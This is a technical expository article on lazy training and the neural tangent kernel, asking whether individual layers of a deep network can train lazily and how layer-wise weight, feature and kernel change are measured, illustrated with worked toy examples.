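# Lazy training layer by layer: why early layers of a deep network may barely move while later layers change

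## What lazy training means, and what it would mean for a single layer

In lazy training, a neural network behaves from start to finish like a linear model built around its random starting point. Its weights usually change very little. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) named the phenomenon. Most of the theory treats a network as a whole, so that either all of it trains lazily or none of it does. But measurements on image-recognition networks suggest that layers near the input tend to change less during training than layers near the output, which raises the question of whether one part of a network can be lazy while the rest is not.

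### Layers, weights and features

A neural network computes its output in stages, called layers. Each layer multiplies the list of numbers it receives by a matrix of adjustable weights, then applies a fixed nonlinear function, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A hidden layer is any layer before the output layer, and the values it computes for a given input are its features. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of units, or neurons, in a layer. Early layers are near the input, and later layers are near the output.

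Convolutional networks, the classic design for images, use small filters in place of one big matrix. A filter is a patch of weights, often three pixels by three. The layer computes the same weighted sum at every position in the image, which produces a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Each map is a channel, and the width of these networks is the number of channels.

Before training, all the weights are drawn at random, and this starting state is called the initialization. Each weight is usually given a variance of one over the number of inputs to its layer, which keeps signals from dying out or blowing up as they pass through a wide network. Gradient descent then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, a measure of the network's error on its training examples, and moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets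 the size of the step. This procedure does not fix how far the weights move in total, or whether all layers move equally far.

### The linear model around the starting point

Write f(x; w) for the output of a network with weights w on input x, and w₀ for the initial weights. Near w₀ the network has a first-order Taylor approximation:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

Here ∇f(x; w₀) is the gradient of the output with respect to all the weights, computed once, at initialization. The right-hand side is the linearization of the network, which is linear in the weights but still a complicated function of the input x, because the gradient is.

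Gradient descent on this model is easy to follow. Take training inputs xᵢ with labels yᵢ and the squared loss ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)². One step with learning rate η changes the weights by −η Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ; w₀). Put that change into the linearization, and the output at any input x changes by

−η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀) · ∇f(x′; w₀)

The function K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018). It is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at x and x′, and it measures how strongly a training step on x′ changes the output at x. The weights themselves no longer appear in the equation.

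Let X stand for all the training inputs and y for all the labels. Each step multiplies the list of training errors by I − ηK(X, X), where I is the identity matrix. If the matrix K(X, X) is invertible and the learning rate is small enough, the errors shrink to zero. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, wrote out the solution for every moment of training, and in the long run it becomes

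f(x) = f(x; w₀) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f(X; w₀))

This is kernel regression, which does not need a neural network, applied to the initial network's errors. The correction depends on the new input x only through its kernel values with the training examples.

In a real network, the gradient changes as the weights move, which changes K. The more K changes during training, the less accurate the formula becomes.

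### A worked example

The smallest network that shows the effect has one hidden neuron and no nonlinearity: f = a·w·x, where w is the early-layer weight and a the later-layer weight. Its gradient has two entries, w·x (for a) and a·x (for w), so

K(x, x′) = (a² + w²) x x′

The general NTK formula for two-layer linear networks in *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) reduces to the same expression when every layer has one unit. If a = 2 and w = 1 at the start, and the network trains on a single example with x = 1 and y = 3, the output begins at 2 and K(1, 1) is 5. The linear model reaches 3 by raising a by 0.2 and w by 0.4. At those weights, the real network outputs 2.2 × 1.4 = 3.08, and its K has grown by 36 percent to 6.8, which is too large a change to treat K as constant.

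Now consider a network with 100 such neurons side by side, whose output is the sum of their outputs divided by √100. Each neuron's weights again have sizes 2 and 1, but their signs are random. In this example, the product of the two weights is positive in 55 neurons and negative in 45. The output at x = 1 is again 2, K is again 5, and the task is the same.

| | One neuron | 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
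| Size of the change in each a | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Size of the change in each w | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Output of the linear model | 3 | 3 |
| Output of the network at the same weights | 3.08 | 3.0008 |
| K(1, 1), before and after | 5 and 6.8 | 5 and 5.018 |
| Distance covered by all weights together | 0.45 | 0.45 |

In this example, K changes by 1.8/n, where n is the number of neurons. With 100 neurons, the linear model is nearly exact.

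### Constancy at infinite width

Jacot and colleagues proved a result of this kind for fully connected networks of any fixed depth. Their networks have standard normal initial weights and a smooth nonlinearity, and each layer's sum is scaled by one over the square root of the width. As the widths of all hidden layers go to infinity, K at initialization converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. In this limit, K stays at that function during training over any finite time in which the total training signal remains bounded, as it does in least-squares training.

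The statement is only approximate at finite width. Lee and colleagues showed that, below a threshold learning rate, a wide network's training path stays within a distance of order 1/√n of its linearization's path. When they trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 128 handwritten digits, the relative change in K fell roughly as 1/n, as in the toy example.

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, traced the effect to curvature. A network departs from linearity because of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of f with respect to the weights. In wide networks with a linear output layer, the size of the Hessian falls like 1/√n while the gradient stays the same size. (In the toy example, the Hessian has size 1 with one neuron and 0.1 with a hundred, and the gradient has length √5 in both.) Liu and colleagues argue that small weight changes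 don't explain the effect. Each weight moves less in the wider network, but there are more weights, and the total distance is the same, as the last row of the table shows.

They also found cases where the result does not hold. If a nonlinear function acts on the final output, K does not stay constant even at great width, although each weight may move only a little. A narrow layer in the middle of an otherwise wide network generally breaks the near-linearity too. Small movement of individual weights therefore does not guarantee laziness, even for a whole network.

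### Lazy and rich training

For the first few steps, any network's training path stays close to that of its linearization. Chizat and colleagues call training lazy when the two paths stay close until training stops. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, describe the regime by its nearly linear dynamics and barely changing NTK, and *From Lazy to Rich* defines it by a constant NTK. These descriptions agree when the NTK is exactly constant, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, K is constant if and only if f is linear in its weights. The lazy regime is also called the kernel regime.

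In the alternative, called the rich regime or feature learning, K evolves during training and the hidden features change by an amount that does not vanish as the network gets wider. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) points out that laziness follows from a choice of scaling and that other infinite-width limits are not lazy. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) explain in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that one such limit comes from shrinking the final layer's initial weights in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, which forces the weights to move further. By contrast, a large output scale pushes a network toward laziness.

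The behaviour of a finite-width network shifts smoothly between the lazy and rich ends, and *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) describes this continuum with a single number, r. When a training step changes a hidden layer's feature vector, the length of that change scales as nʳ, where n is the width. At the lazy end r is 0, and at the rich end it is ½. The feature vector itself has length of order √n, so its relative change shrinks as width grows, except at the rich end.

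### What a lazy network cannot do

A lazy network can fit its training data. If K(X, X) is invertible, the trained linear model has zero error on every training example. But such a network learns no new features. The linear model represents each input x by the gradient ∇f(x; w₀), which the random initial weights fix before training begins. Training only changes how much each entry of the gradient contributes to the output. In an image network, a filter that responded to a random speckle pattern at the start would still respond to nearly the same pattern at the end.

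On many tasks, lazy training requires more examples. Simon and colleagues note that linearized models often overestimate how many examples a network needs. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) write in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that a kernel that adapts to the task can need far fewer examples when the initial kernel suits the task poorly, and that networks in practice often operate far from the lazy limit. The effect of lazy training seems to depend on the architecture, though. In tests by Geiger and colleagues, fully connected networks generally did better when lazy, but convolutional networks did not.

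Some researchers object to the phrase "no new features". In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) found that in wide ReLU networks, the change in each hidden neuron shrinks toward zero as width grows, but the length of the vector of all these changes does not. They conclude that the split into lazy and feature-learning regimes may be too simple. Likewise, in the toy example with x = 1, each hidden value changes by 0.04 in the wide network and by 0.4 in the narrow one, but the vector of changes has length 0.4 in both.

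Whether this counts as feature learning depends on how the change is measured. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, require the change in a layer's features to grow like √n, as the features themselves do. The wide toy network doesn't meet that standard. Its hidden vector has length 10, so a change of 0.4 is 4 percent, compared with 40 percent for the single neuron, and the percentage goes to zero as neurons are added. Relative change seems the better measure of whether a layer has come to represent its inputs differently. St-Arnaud and colleagues do, however, correct the looser claim that nothing happens in the hidden layers at all.

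The early layers of a lazy network can account for much of the change in its output, even though each of their weights barely moves. Lee and colleagues write the NTK as a sum with one term for each layer. In the toy network, the early weights contribute a² = 4 and the later weights w² = 1, so the early layer accounts for four fifths of the change in the output. The share is the same with 100 neurons, where no early weight moves by more than 0.04. Jacot and colleagues make a similar point about their infinite-width limit, where single activations hardly vary but their collective variation lets the lower layers learn.

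### Three claims about one layer

"Lazy" has a reasonably settled meaning for a whole network, but it could mean any of three things for a single layer. We write W for the layer's weight matrix and h(x) for its features.

- **Small weight change:** the difference between W and its initial value is small compared with that initial value.
- **Small feature change:** for typical inputs x, h(x) after training is close to h(x) before training, relative to its length.
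- **Near-linearity:** a first-order Taylor approximation in W stays accurate over the distance that W actually travels.

Near-linearity is the criterion closest to the original meaning of laziness. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a version of it. They call a layer lazy when its features stay close to their linearization in the weights of that layer or of an earlier one, and they look for scaling rules for transformers under which no layer is lazy in this sense.

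Small weight change does not imply small feature change. Two lines are enough to show it:

1. Let W be an n × n matrix of random weights with variance 1/n, so that its size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is about √n, and Wh is about as long as the layer's input h.
2. Add ΔW = u hᵀ/‖h‖, where u is any vector of length 1: the size of ΔW is only 1, but the layer's output changes by ‖h‖u, a vector as long as h.

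For n = 10,000, the weights have changed by 1 percent and the features by about 100 percent. The small update has this large effect because all of its size is in the direction of h, while the random matrix's size is spread over thousands of directions, most of them unrelated to h.

Gradient descent produces updates of exactly the form in this example. For a single training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is a column vector times the layer's input written as a row, just like ΔW. Averaging over many examples weakens this structure less than one might expect. Yang and colleagues computed updates for networks of width 300 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and found that the effective number of directions in an update stayed below 10 out of a possible 300, even for large batches. They conclude that whether wide networks' weights hardly move, as is commonly said,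 depends on how one measures the movement.

Features can also change in a layer whose own weights stand still. Leaving out the nonlinearity, Karkada splits the change in a layer's features into three parts:

Δh = ΔW h₋ + W Δh₋ + ΔW Δh₋

where h₋ stands for the features of the layer before. The middle term passes on changes from earlier layers through the old weights, and it is there even when ΔW is zero. The first layer is the exception. Its input is the image itself, which training does not alter, so any change in its features must come from its own weights.

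Near-linearity is also separate from the other two claims. If the last layer of a network has no nonlinearity after it, the output is exactly linear in that layer's weights. If only that layer is trained, as Lee and colleagues observe, the network and its linearization are identical however far the weights move, even if they double in size.

A network can be linear in each layer separately and still not be lazy. The output a·w·x is linear in a when w is fixed and linear in w when a is fixed, yet the kernel in the one-neuron example went from 5 to 6.8 because both weights moved at once. Changes in a later layer can also make an early layer's linearization out of date. The early weight w contributes a² to the kernel, so if a grows from 2 to 3 while w stays fixed, that contribution goes from 4 to 9. An early layer's weights may therefore stay still in a network that is far from lazy, and a small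 change to those weights may have a quite different effect at the end of training than at the start.

In *Investigating Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Layer-Wise Weight Change*, Agrawal, Tendle and colleagues (2020) reported that early layers of convolutional networks generally show less relative weight change than later ones, with some exceptions near the output on easier tasks. They measured only weights and did not track features or compare the networks with their linearizations, so their results do not show that early layers are lazy. They interpret small changes as a sign that a layer is close to its optimum. Because they compare the weights at one point in training with those shortly before, a layer could show little change either because it never left its starting point or because it moved a long way early on and then settled.

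## How change is measured layer by layer

The ambiguity in the results of Agrawal and colleagues is typical of the subject. Every common measure of change in a layer can be high when the layer has learned nothing, or low when it has learned a good deal. These are the main ones:

| Measure | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Relative weight change (RWC) | ‖Wₜ − Wₜ₋₁‖₁ / ‖Wₜ₋₁‖₁ | Weights now and one epoch earlier |
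| Distance from initialization | ‖Wₜ − W₀‖ / ‖W₀‖ | Weights now and at the start |
| Spectral distance from initialization | σ(Wₜ − W₀) / σ(W₀) | The same, by greatest effect on any input |
| Cosine distance | 1 − ⟨W₀, Wₜ⟩ / (‖W₀‖ ‖Wₜ‖) | Directions of the weights, ignoring size |
| Feature change | average over x of ‖hₜ(x) − h₀(x)‖ / ‖h₀(x)‖ | Features now and at the start |
| Kernel distance, S | 1 − ⟨K₀, Kₜ⟩ / (‖K₀‖ ‖Kₜ‖) | The NTK now and at the start |
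| Linearization error | ‖fₜ − fₜˡⁱⁿ‖ / ‖fₜ − f₀‖ | Outputs of the network and of its linear model |

Here Wₜ is a layer's weight matrix after t epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Kₜ is the table of NTK values for all pairs from a fixed set of examples. The L1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries. Without a subscript, ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, called the Frobenius norm for matrices. The spectral norm σ(W) is the largest factor by which W can multiply a vector's length. ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of A and B.

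### Change from one epoch to the next

RWC measures how fast a layer's weights change relative to their size. Dividing by the layer's own weights makes layers of different sizes comparable, since a change of 0.01 matters more to a weight of 0.02 than to a weight of 1. Because it uses the L1 norm, RWC is not very sensitive to change concentrated in a few weights. If a layer has 10,000 weights of size 1 and one of them moves by 100, RWC is 1 percent, while the same ratio in the Frobenius norm is 100 percent. The two ratios roughly agree when the change is spread evenly over the layer.

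The larger problem is that speed doesn't account for direction. Take two layers whose weights keep a roughly constant size. Layer A moves by 1 percent of that size per epoch, always in the same direction, so after 100 epochs it is about 100 × 1 = 100 percent away from its start. Layer B moves by 3 percent per epoch, each time in a new random direction. Random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the squares of B's step lengths add up to the square of its total distance, and B ends about √100 × 3 = 30 percent away.

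| After 100 epochs | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| RWC in each epoch | 1% | 3% |
| Distance from initialization | about 100% | about 30% |

RWC ranks B above A in every epoch, although A ends up more than three times as far from where it began.

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer (2018), in *Layer rotation*, built a training method that fixes how far each layer's weights turn at every step. They warned that the same turn per step would produce less total turning if the weights oscillated around a minimum. But in their tests on five image-classification tasks, controlling the turn per step also controlled the total turn well. This relationship was weaker in the first and last layers, which complicates comparisons between the two ends of a network.

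### Distance from the starting weights

Measuring from initialization removes this problem. *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (Chou, Le and colleagues, 2025) lists the Frobenius version among the conventional measures of feature learning. But the Frobenius norm depends only on the total size of a change, not on how the change affects the layer's output.

A 1024 × 1024 matrix of random weights with typical size 1/√1024, or 1/32, has a Frobenius norm of 32. Its spectral norm is about 2. This estimate comes from a standard result on random matrices that Yang and colleagues use, which multiplies the typical entry size by the sum of the square roots of the two dimensions, giving (32 + 32)/32. Suppose training adds an update like the one in the previous section, a column vector times a row vector, with spectral norm 1. The update's Frobenius norm is also 1, because a rank-one matrix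 acts on only one input direction. The weights therefore change by 1/32, about 3 percent, in the Frobenius norm and by 1/2, or 50 percent, in the spectral norm.

For comparison, a random update with the same Frobenius norm has hardly any effect:

| Relative change | Rank-one update | Random update |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 3% | 3% |
| Spectral norm | 50% | 3% |
| Layer's output, for an input in the rank-one update's direction | 100% | 3% |

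Even the spectral-norm figure understates how much the rank-one update changes the output for inputs aligned with it, because the random matrix doubles the length of only a few vectors.

Yang and colleagues trained fully connected networks, with hidden widths from 16 to 4,096, to tell airplanes from automobiles in 200 small photographs. Under the maximal update parameterization (μP), a set of layer-specific scaling rules meant to keep feature change independent of width, the middle layer's spectral distance and feature change stayed roughly constant as the width grew. Its Frobenius distance kept falling, which on its own would have made the widest networks look close to lazy.

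The same effect distorts comparisons between layers of one network. Yang and colleagues derive a scaling in which a low-rank update large enough to change the features substantially has a relative Frobenius size of about 1/√n in a layer of width n, or 12 percent for 64 channels and 4 percent for 512. Convolutional networks usually get wider toward the output, so the Frobenius norm should understate change in later layers more than in early ones. RWC has the same bias because it also depends on the sizes of the entries. If updates are low-rank, this bias cannot be the cause of the smaller change measured in early layers, because it makes later layers look as if they change less.

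Spectral distance measures only the strongest direction of change, so a large change in one direction gives the same value as equally large changes in a hundred directions. It also takes a lot of computation.

### The angle between current and initial weights

Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer combine all of a layer's weights into one vector and track the cosine distance between its current and initial values. The distance is 0 when the vector points in its original direction and 1 when it is perpendicular to it. In the example of layers A and B, if each vector's norm stays the same, A's vector turns by about 57 degrees and B's by about 17, which gives cosine distances of 0.46 and 0.04.

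Cosine distance ignores the size of the weights, which is useful when size doesn't affect the network's output but misleading when it does. For example, if training triples all the weights of an output layer, the network's predictions become far more confident, but the cosine distance stays at 0.

A distance of 1 does not by itself show that a layer has learned. Weights that drift at random for long enough also reach it, because unrelated vectors with thousands of entries are almost perpendicular. With high learning rates, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer saw abrupt rotations that did not improve the training loss, and they restrict their conclusions to rotation that accompanies actual training. Like the Frobenius norm, the angle does not distinguish a low-rank change from a scattered one. The rank-one update in the 1024 × 1024 example turns the weights by less than 2 degrees.

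### Change in features

The most direct way to find out whether a layer represents its inputs differently is to feed it the same inputs before and after training. The difficulty is in deciding which layer to credit. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, split the change into two parts. With h as the layer's output before the nonlinearity, and z as the input it receives from the layer before, the split is

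Δh = ΔW zₜ + W₀ Δz

The term ΔW zₜ is the effective update, which comes from the change in the layer's own weights. The term W₀ Δz is the propagating update, which is the change in the layer's input multiplied by its old weights. The split is exact. It counts the interaction between the two changes as part of the effective update, whereas Karkada's three-part version keeps the interaction separate.

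In the one-neuron network of the previous section, where a went from 2 to 2.2 and w from 1 to 1.4, the output rose by 1.08. The later layer's effective update is 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28, and its propagating update is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. About three quarters of the change at the later layer therefore came from the change in the early layer's weight. In a deeper network, a measure of feature change may rise toward the output only because changes accumulate from layer to layer. Separating out each layer's own contribution requires measuring the effective updates.

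Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, connect the effective part to weight change. For a single training step,

relative feature change = (α(ΔW) / α(W)) × ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖

where α(M) = ‖MZ‖ / (‖M‖ ‖Z‖) for a batch of inputs Z. The number α, called alignment, lies between 0 and 1 and is high when the rows of M point in similar directions to the inputs. For random weights with C inputs it is about 1/√C. For an update computed from a single example and applied to that example, it is 1. The ratio of the two is then √C, or 32 when C = 1024, and this is the factor that turned a 3 percent change in weights into a 100 percent change in output above.

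When Kosson and colleagues trained language models, the factor fell quickly to about 1, so a given relative change in the weights moved the features far less than it would have at the start. They attribute the fall to batches that are large compared with the width. Haas and colleagues measured accumulated changes rather than single steps, using a version of the spectral norm, and found that alignment declined only somewhat during training and depended little on width. They also caution that measures based on entry size can mislead, because the accumulated update spreads over more and more directions. On either account, the ratio of feature change to weight change is not fixed, even within one layer.

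Feature change can exaggerate too. If every feature of a layer doubles, the measured change is 100 percent, although the next layer could undo it by halving its weights. One alternative for ReLU networks is to measure the fraction of units that switch between zero and positive for the same inputs. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) use this measure for whole networks in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*. It is unaffected by doubling the features, but also by any other change that doesn't switch units between zero and positive.

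None of these measures shows whether the change was useful, or whether the layer needed to change at all. Chou and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process inputs in sequence, on simple decision tasks from neuroscience. Some networks began with low-rank random weights and others with high-rank ones. The low-rank networks changed more, which would normally count as richer learning. But after training, a linear rule could tell the categories apart about equally easily using the features of either kind of network. The high-rank networks had started with better features and had less to improve. Early layers of an image network might likewise change little because their random filters are already adequate, and measuring change alone cannot rule this out.

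### Kernel distance

Laziness concerns change in the neural tangent kernel (NTK), so changes in weights and features are only indirect evidence of it. Fort and colleagues compare the NTK at two times using the kernel distance S. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) describes S as near 0 in the lazy regime and well above 0 in the rich regime. Fort and colleagues also compute a kernel velocity by taking S between two moments 0.4 epochs apart and dividing it by that interval. This measures how fast the kernel changes, roughly as RWC does for the weights.

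S ignores the overall scale of the kernel. In the one-neuron network with a single training example, K grew by 36 percent, enough to make the linear model inaccurate, but S was exactly 0. A low S therefore means that the kernel has kept its shape (which examples influence which), though it may still have grown.

One can also compute S for each layer's part of the NTK. For a fully connected layer ℓ, that part is

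Kℓ(x, x′) = ⟨δ(x), δ(x′)⟩ × ⟨z(x), z(x′)⟩

where z is the layer's input and δ is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the layer's sums before the nonlinearity. The layer's own weights do not appear directly. Its part of the kernel changes when earlier layers change z or later layers change δ, and its own weights matter only through the nonlinearity, by altering which units are active.

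This can produce quite misleading results. Kunin and colleagues study the network f = a·(w·x), with one hidden neuron and an input x of several numbers. With equal learning rates, its NTK is

K(x, x′) = a² (x·x′) + (w·x)(w·x′)

The term a² (x·x′) belongs to the early weights w, and (w·x)(w·x′) belongs to the later weight a. If a stays at 1 while w turns from (1, 0) to (0, 1), only the early layer moves. But on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), S is 0 for the early layer's part of the kernel, 1 (its maximum) for the later layer's part, and 0.2 for the whole network.

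A layer's kernel distance measures how much the effect of a training step in that layer has changed since the start of training. It depends on the rest of the network, so a low value for an early layer does not mean that the layer's own weights stayed the same.

### The error of the linearization

A simpler test, based on the definition of laziness, is to compare the network's outputs with those of its linearization at the same weights. Dividing the difference by the total change in output since the start of training gives an error of 7 percent (0.08/1.08) for the one-neuron network and 0.08 percent for the one with 100 neurons. Unlike S, this measure detects a change in the kernel's scale.

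To measure a single layer, one can change only that layer's weights and compare the network's output with a first-order approximation in those weights. The result depends on whether the other layers are held at their initial or final values. The comparison also leaves out interactions between layers, which account for the whole 7 percent in the one-neuron network.

Another version of the test trains the linear model separately and compares the result with the fully trained network. Fort and colleagues extend this by training the real network for a while, linearizing it again at that point, and then training only the linear model. If linearizing later gives a much better linear model, the network's gradients must have become more useful during training. This method can show when the network learns features, but not which layers learn them.

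### Batch normalization

Most modern convolutional networks use batch normalization, which rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread over the current batch of images. If it directly follows a convolutional layer, multiplying one of the layer's filters by any positive number does not change the output, because the normalization divides that number out. With this scale invariance, a measure that depends on the size of the weights can show a change even when the network computes the same function. For example, doubling a filter's weights counts as a 100 percent change from their initial values by the Frobenius measure.

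The size of the weights still affects how the layer trains. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023) describe two consequences of scale invariance in *Rotational Equilibrium*. The gradient is always perpendicular to the weights, because rescaling them doesn't change the loss, and its norm is inversely proportional to the norm of the weights. If a filter is twice as large, its gradient is half as large, so a plain gradient step produces a quarter of the relative change. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore have a fourfold difference in RWC at the next step.

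With batch normalization, the angle between a filter's initial and trained weights seems to be the natural measure of change. It has to be measured separately for each filter, because batch normalization makes each filter scale-invariant on its own, and the relative sizes of the filters in a layer can drift. If all the filters start at equal size and half of them triple in size, the vector of all the layer's weights turns by about 27 degrees even if no filter changes direction.

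### Weight decay and rotational equilibrium

Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, whether or not the layer is learning. It usually multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient.

This effect can be large with the settings that Agrawal and colleagues used for ResNet-18, a convolutional network with batch normalization: a constant learning rate of 0.1, a decay coefficient of 0.0001 and momentum of 0.9. Momentum carries part of each step over into the following ones, and at 0.9 it makes the effective learning rate ten times as large (Defazio, 2025, *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*). Decay then shrinks the weights by about 0.01 percent per step. With batches of 128 images, a common choice, an epoch on CIFAR-10 has 391 steps. A layer that received no gradient at all would show an RWC of nearly 4 percent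 in every epoch. After the 150 epochs of the experiment, its distance from initialization in the Frobenius norm would be 99.7 percent of its initial norm, although its angle would not have changed.

By the same calculation, only 0.3 percent of the original weights would remain at the end of training, so if a layer that does learn still has weights of appreciable size, almost all of that size must have come from later updates. A low RWC in such a network is therefore not evidence that the layer has stayed near its starting point.

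In layers with normalization, decay has a further effect. Because the gradient g is perpendicular to the weights, each gradient step makes them longer, by Pythagoras' theorem, while decay makes them shorter. For gradient descent without momentum, Defazio writes the squared size after one step as

(1 − ηλ)² ‖W‖² + η² ‖g‖²

The size stops changing when this equals ‖W‖². Dropping a tiny term in λ², that happens when 2ηλ‖W‖² = η²‖g‖², and the relative size of each gradient step is then

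η‖g‖ / ‖W‖ = √(2ηλ)

Kosson and colleagues call this state rotational equilibrium, and they extend the formula to other training methods by treating the updates as a random walk. With momentum α, the expected rotation per step is √(2ηλ/(1 + α)) radians. For AdamW, which adapts the step for each weight, it is √(2ηλ(1 − β)/(1 + β)), where β is its momentum setting. Neither formula depends on the layer, the size of its gradients or what it has learned.

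Experiments support the prediction. Defazio trained a ResNet-50, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, on ImageNet photographs at a constant learning rate. The ratio of gradient size to weight size started at a different value in each normalized layer, but all the ratios soon converged to the predicted one. Kosson and colleagues found the same for rotation in a ResNet-50 and a small language model. However, the balance depends on the training method. When they trained a ResNet-18 with an older form of decay for adaptive methods, which rescales the decay term along with the gradient, rotation differed between layers by a factor of about 30.

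With the settings Agrawal and colleagues used, the formula gives a rotation per step of 0.32 percent of the weights' size in ResNet-18 and 0.51 percent in VGG-19, their other network with batch normalization. If the steps were pure noise, the ResNet-18 rotations would add up to an RWC of roughly 28 percent per epoch (again with batches of 128), and this RWC would be the same for every normalized layer. Something else must therefore explain the differences they report between layers. The layers may not yet have reached equilibrium, or their steps may cancel to different degrees over an epoch, as in the example of layers A and B. In either case, the differences in RWC would not directly measure how much each layer had learned.

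Kosson and colleagues show that weights that start below their equilibrium size turn faster at first than they will later, and weights that start above it turn more slowly. Lowering the learning rate late in training reduces the equilibrium size, which moves the weights out of equilibrium again. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the norm of the weights under constant weight decay fell by roughly 60 percent from its peak as the learning rate dropped to a tenth of its maximum. When the weight decay was scaled down along with the learning rate, the norm hardly changed.

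The output layer usually has no normalization after it and behaves differently from the other layers. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) explains why for networks trained with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. Once the network classifies an example correctly, larger output weights make it more confident and lower the loss further, so the update tends to point along the weights instead of perpendicular to them, which partly cancels the weight decay. In the ResNet-50 of Kosson and colleagues, the final layer's weights accordingly rotated more slowly than those of the other layers, so a comparison of early and later layers is cleaner without it.

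## How the starting size of the weights decides which layers move

The overall scale of a network's starting weights strongly affects whether it trains lazily. The relative scale of the weights in different layers determines which layer moves first, and can also make the whole network train more or less lazily.

### Scaling up the whole network

Chizat and colleagues argue that almost any model with adjustable weights, not just a neural network, trains lazily if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large factor.

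Their argument begins with a single gradient step. The step lowers the loss, but it also changes the gradient ∇f, which the linearization treats as fixed. Training is lazy if the loss falls by a large fraction while the gradient changes by a small one. For the squared loss, the fractional change in the gradient divided by the fractional fall in the loss is, up to a constant, at most

κ = ‖f(w₀) − y‖ × ‖∇²f(w₀)‖ / ‖∇f(w₀)‖²

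The distance ‖f(w₀) − y‖ is how far the initial outputs are from the labels. The Hessian ∇²f(w₀) measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. The gradient ∇f(w₀) measures how much the outputs change for a given change in the weights, so when the gradient is large, the weights can stay close to their starting values. A value of κ far below 1 guarantees lazy training, although training can also be lazy when κ is large.

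The one-neuron network f = a·w·x with a = 2, w = 1 and a target of 3 has an initial error of 1, a Hessian of size 1 and a squared gradient of 5, so κ = 0.2. With 100 neurons, the Hessian shrinks to 0.1 and κ to 0.02. The change in the NTK shrinks a hundredfold, from 36 percent to 0.36 percent, while κ shrinks only tenfold, because κ is based on the worst direction in which the weights could move.

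Multiplying the output by s multiplies the Hessian by s and the squared gradient by s². If the initial output is zero, the error doesn't depend on s, and κ falls as 1/s. If it isn't zero, the error eventually grows in proportion to s as well, and κ levels off. The argument therefore requires an initial output near zero. Subtracting the initial output from the model achieves this, as does pairing every hidden neuron with a copy that has the same incoming weights and a negated outgoing weight.

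Subtracting the initial output of the one-neuron network gives the model s(a·w − 2) at x = 1. With a target of 1, the initial error is the same as before. At the weights that solve the linear model, the results are:

| Output factor s | Change in a | Change in w | Output of the network | Growth of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.08 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 1.008 | 3.2% |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 1.0008 | 0.32% |

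Chizat and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If the loss is rescaled to keep the speed of learning comparable, how far the weights move in a fixed training time shrinks as 1/s, and so does the gap between the network's outputs and those of its linearization. Larger starting weights have a similar effect. In a ReLU network with q layers and no bias terms, multiplying all the weights by λ multiplies the output by λ^q, so doubling the weights of a two-layer network is equivalent to s = 4.

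One experiment tested how lazy training affects error on new inputs. Two-layer ReLU "student" networks with 50 hidden neurons were trained to imitate a "teacher" network with three, using 1,000 training inputs with 100 coordinates each. All the students' starting weights had variance τ², and their neurons were paired so that their initial outputs cancelled to zero. As τ grew, the error on new inputs rose until it levelled off at that of the linearized model. Stopping training at the best moment did not remove the gap between small and large τ. In a two-dimensional version with 20 neurons and 15 examples, students with small and large starting weights both fitted the data, but only those with small weights turned their neurons toward the teacher's directions.

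The overall scale doesn't affect how far one layer moves relative to the other. In the table, w moves twice as far as a for every value of s. For one layer to move while another stays put, the layers have to differ in some way.

### A quantity that training cannot change

Kunin and colleagues analyse the difference between layers in the one-neuron network f = a(w·x), where w is a vector. They let each layer have its own learning rate, η_w or η_a, and they study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the product a·w. By the chain rule, the weights change at the rates

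da/dt = −η_a (w·g)

dw/dt = −η_w a g

How fast each layer moves depends on the size of the other layer's weights. If w is large and a is small, a moves quickly and w moves slowly.

Two more lines reveal a constraint on the whole of training:

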